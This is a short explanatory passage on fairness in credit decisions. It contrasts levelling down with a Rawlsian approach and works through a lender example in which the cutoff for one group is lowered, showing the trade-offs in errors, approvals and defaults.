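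A lender can prevent levelling down by forbidding any reduction in group 1's approvals. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026) compares two definitions of fairness. Giving more weight to equality between groups can reduce the better-off group's acceptance rate, but giving more weight to Rawls's principle of improving the position of the worst-off reduces neither group's rate.

For the example lender, this means keeping group 1's cutoff at 0.50 and lowering group 0's to 0.30. This adds 200 mistakes per 10,000 instead of 120, but 100 more people in every 1,000 get a loan. Most of the new borrowers will default, including seven in ten of those at the new cutoff, and a refusal might have been better for those who do.
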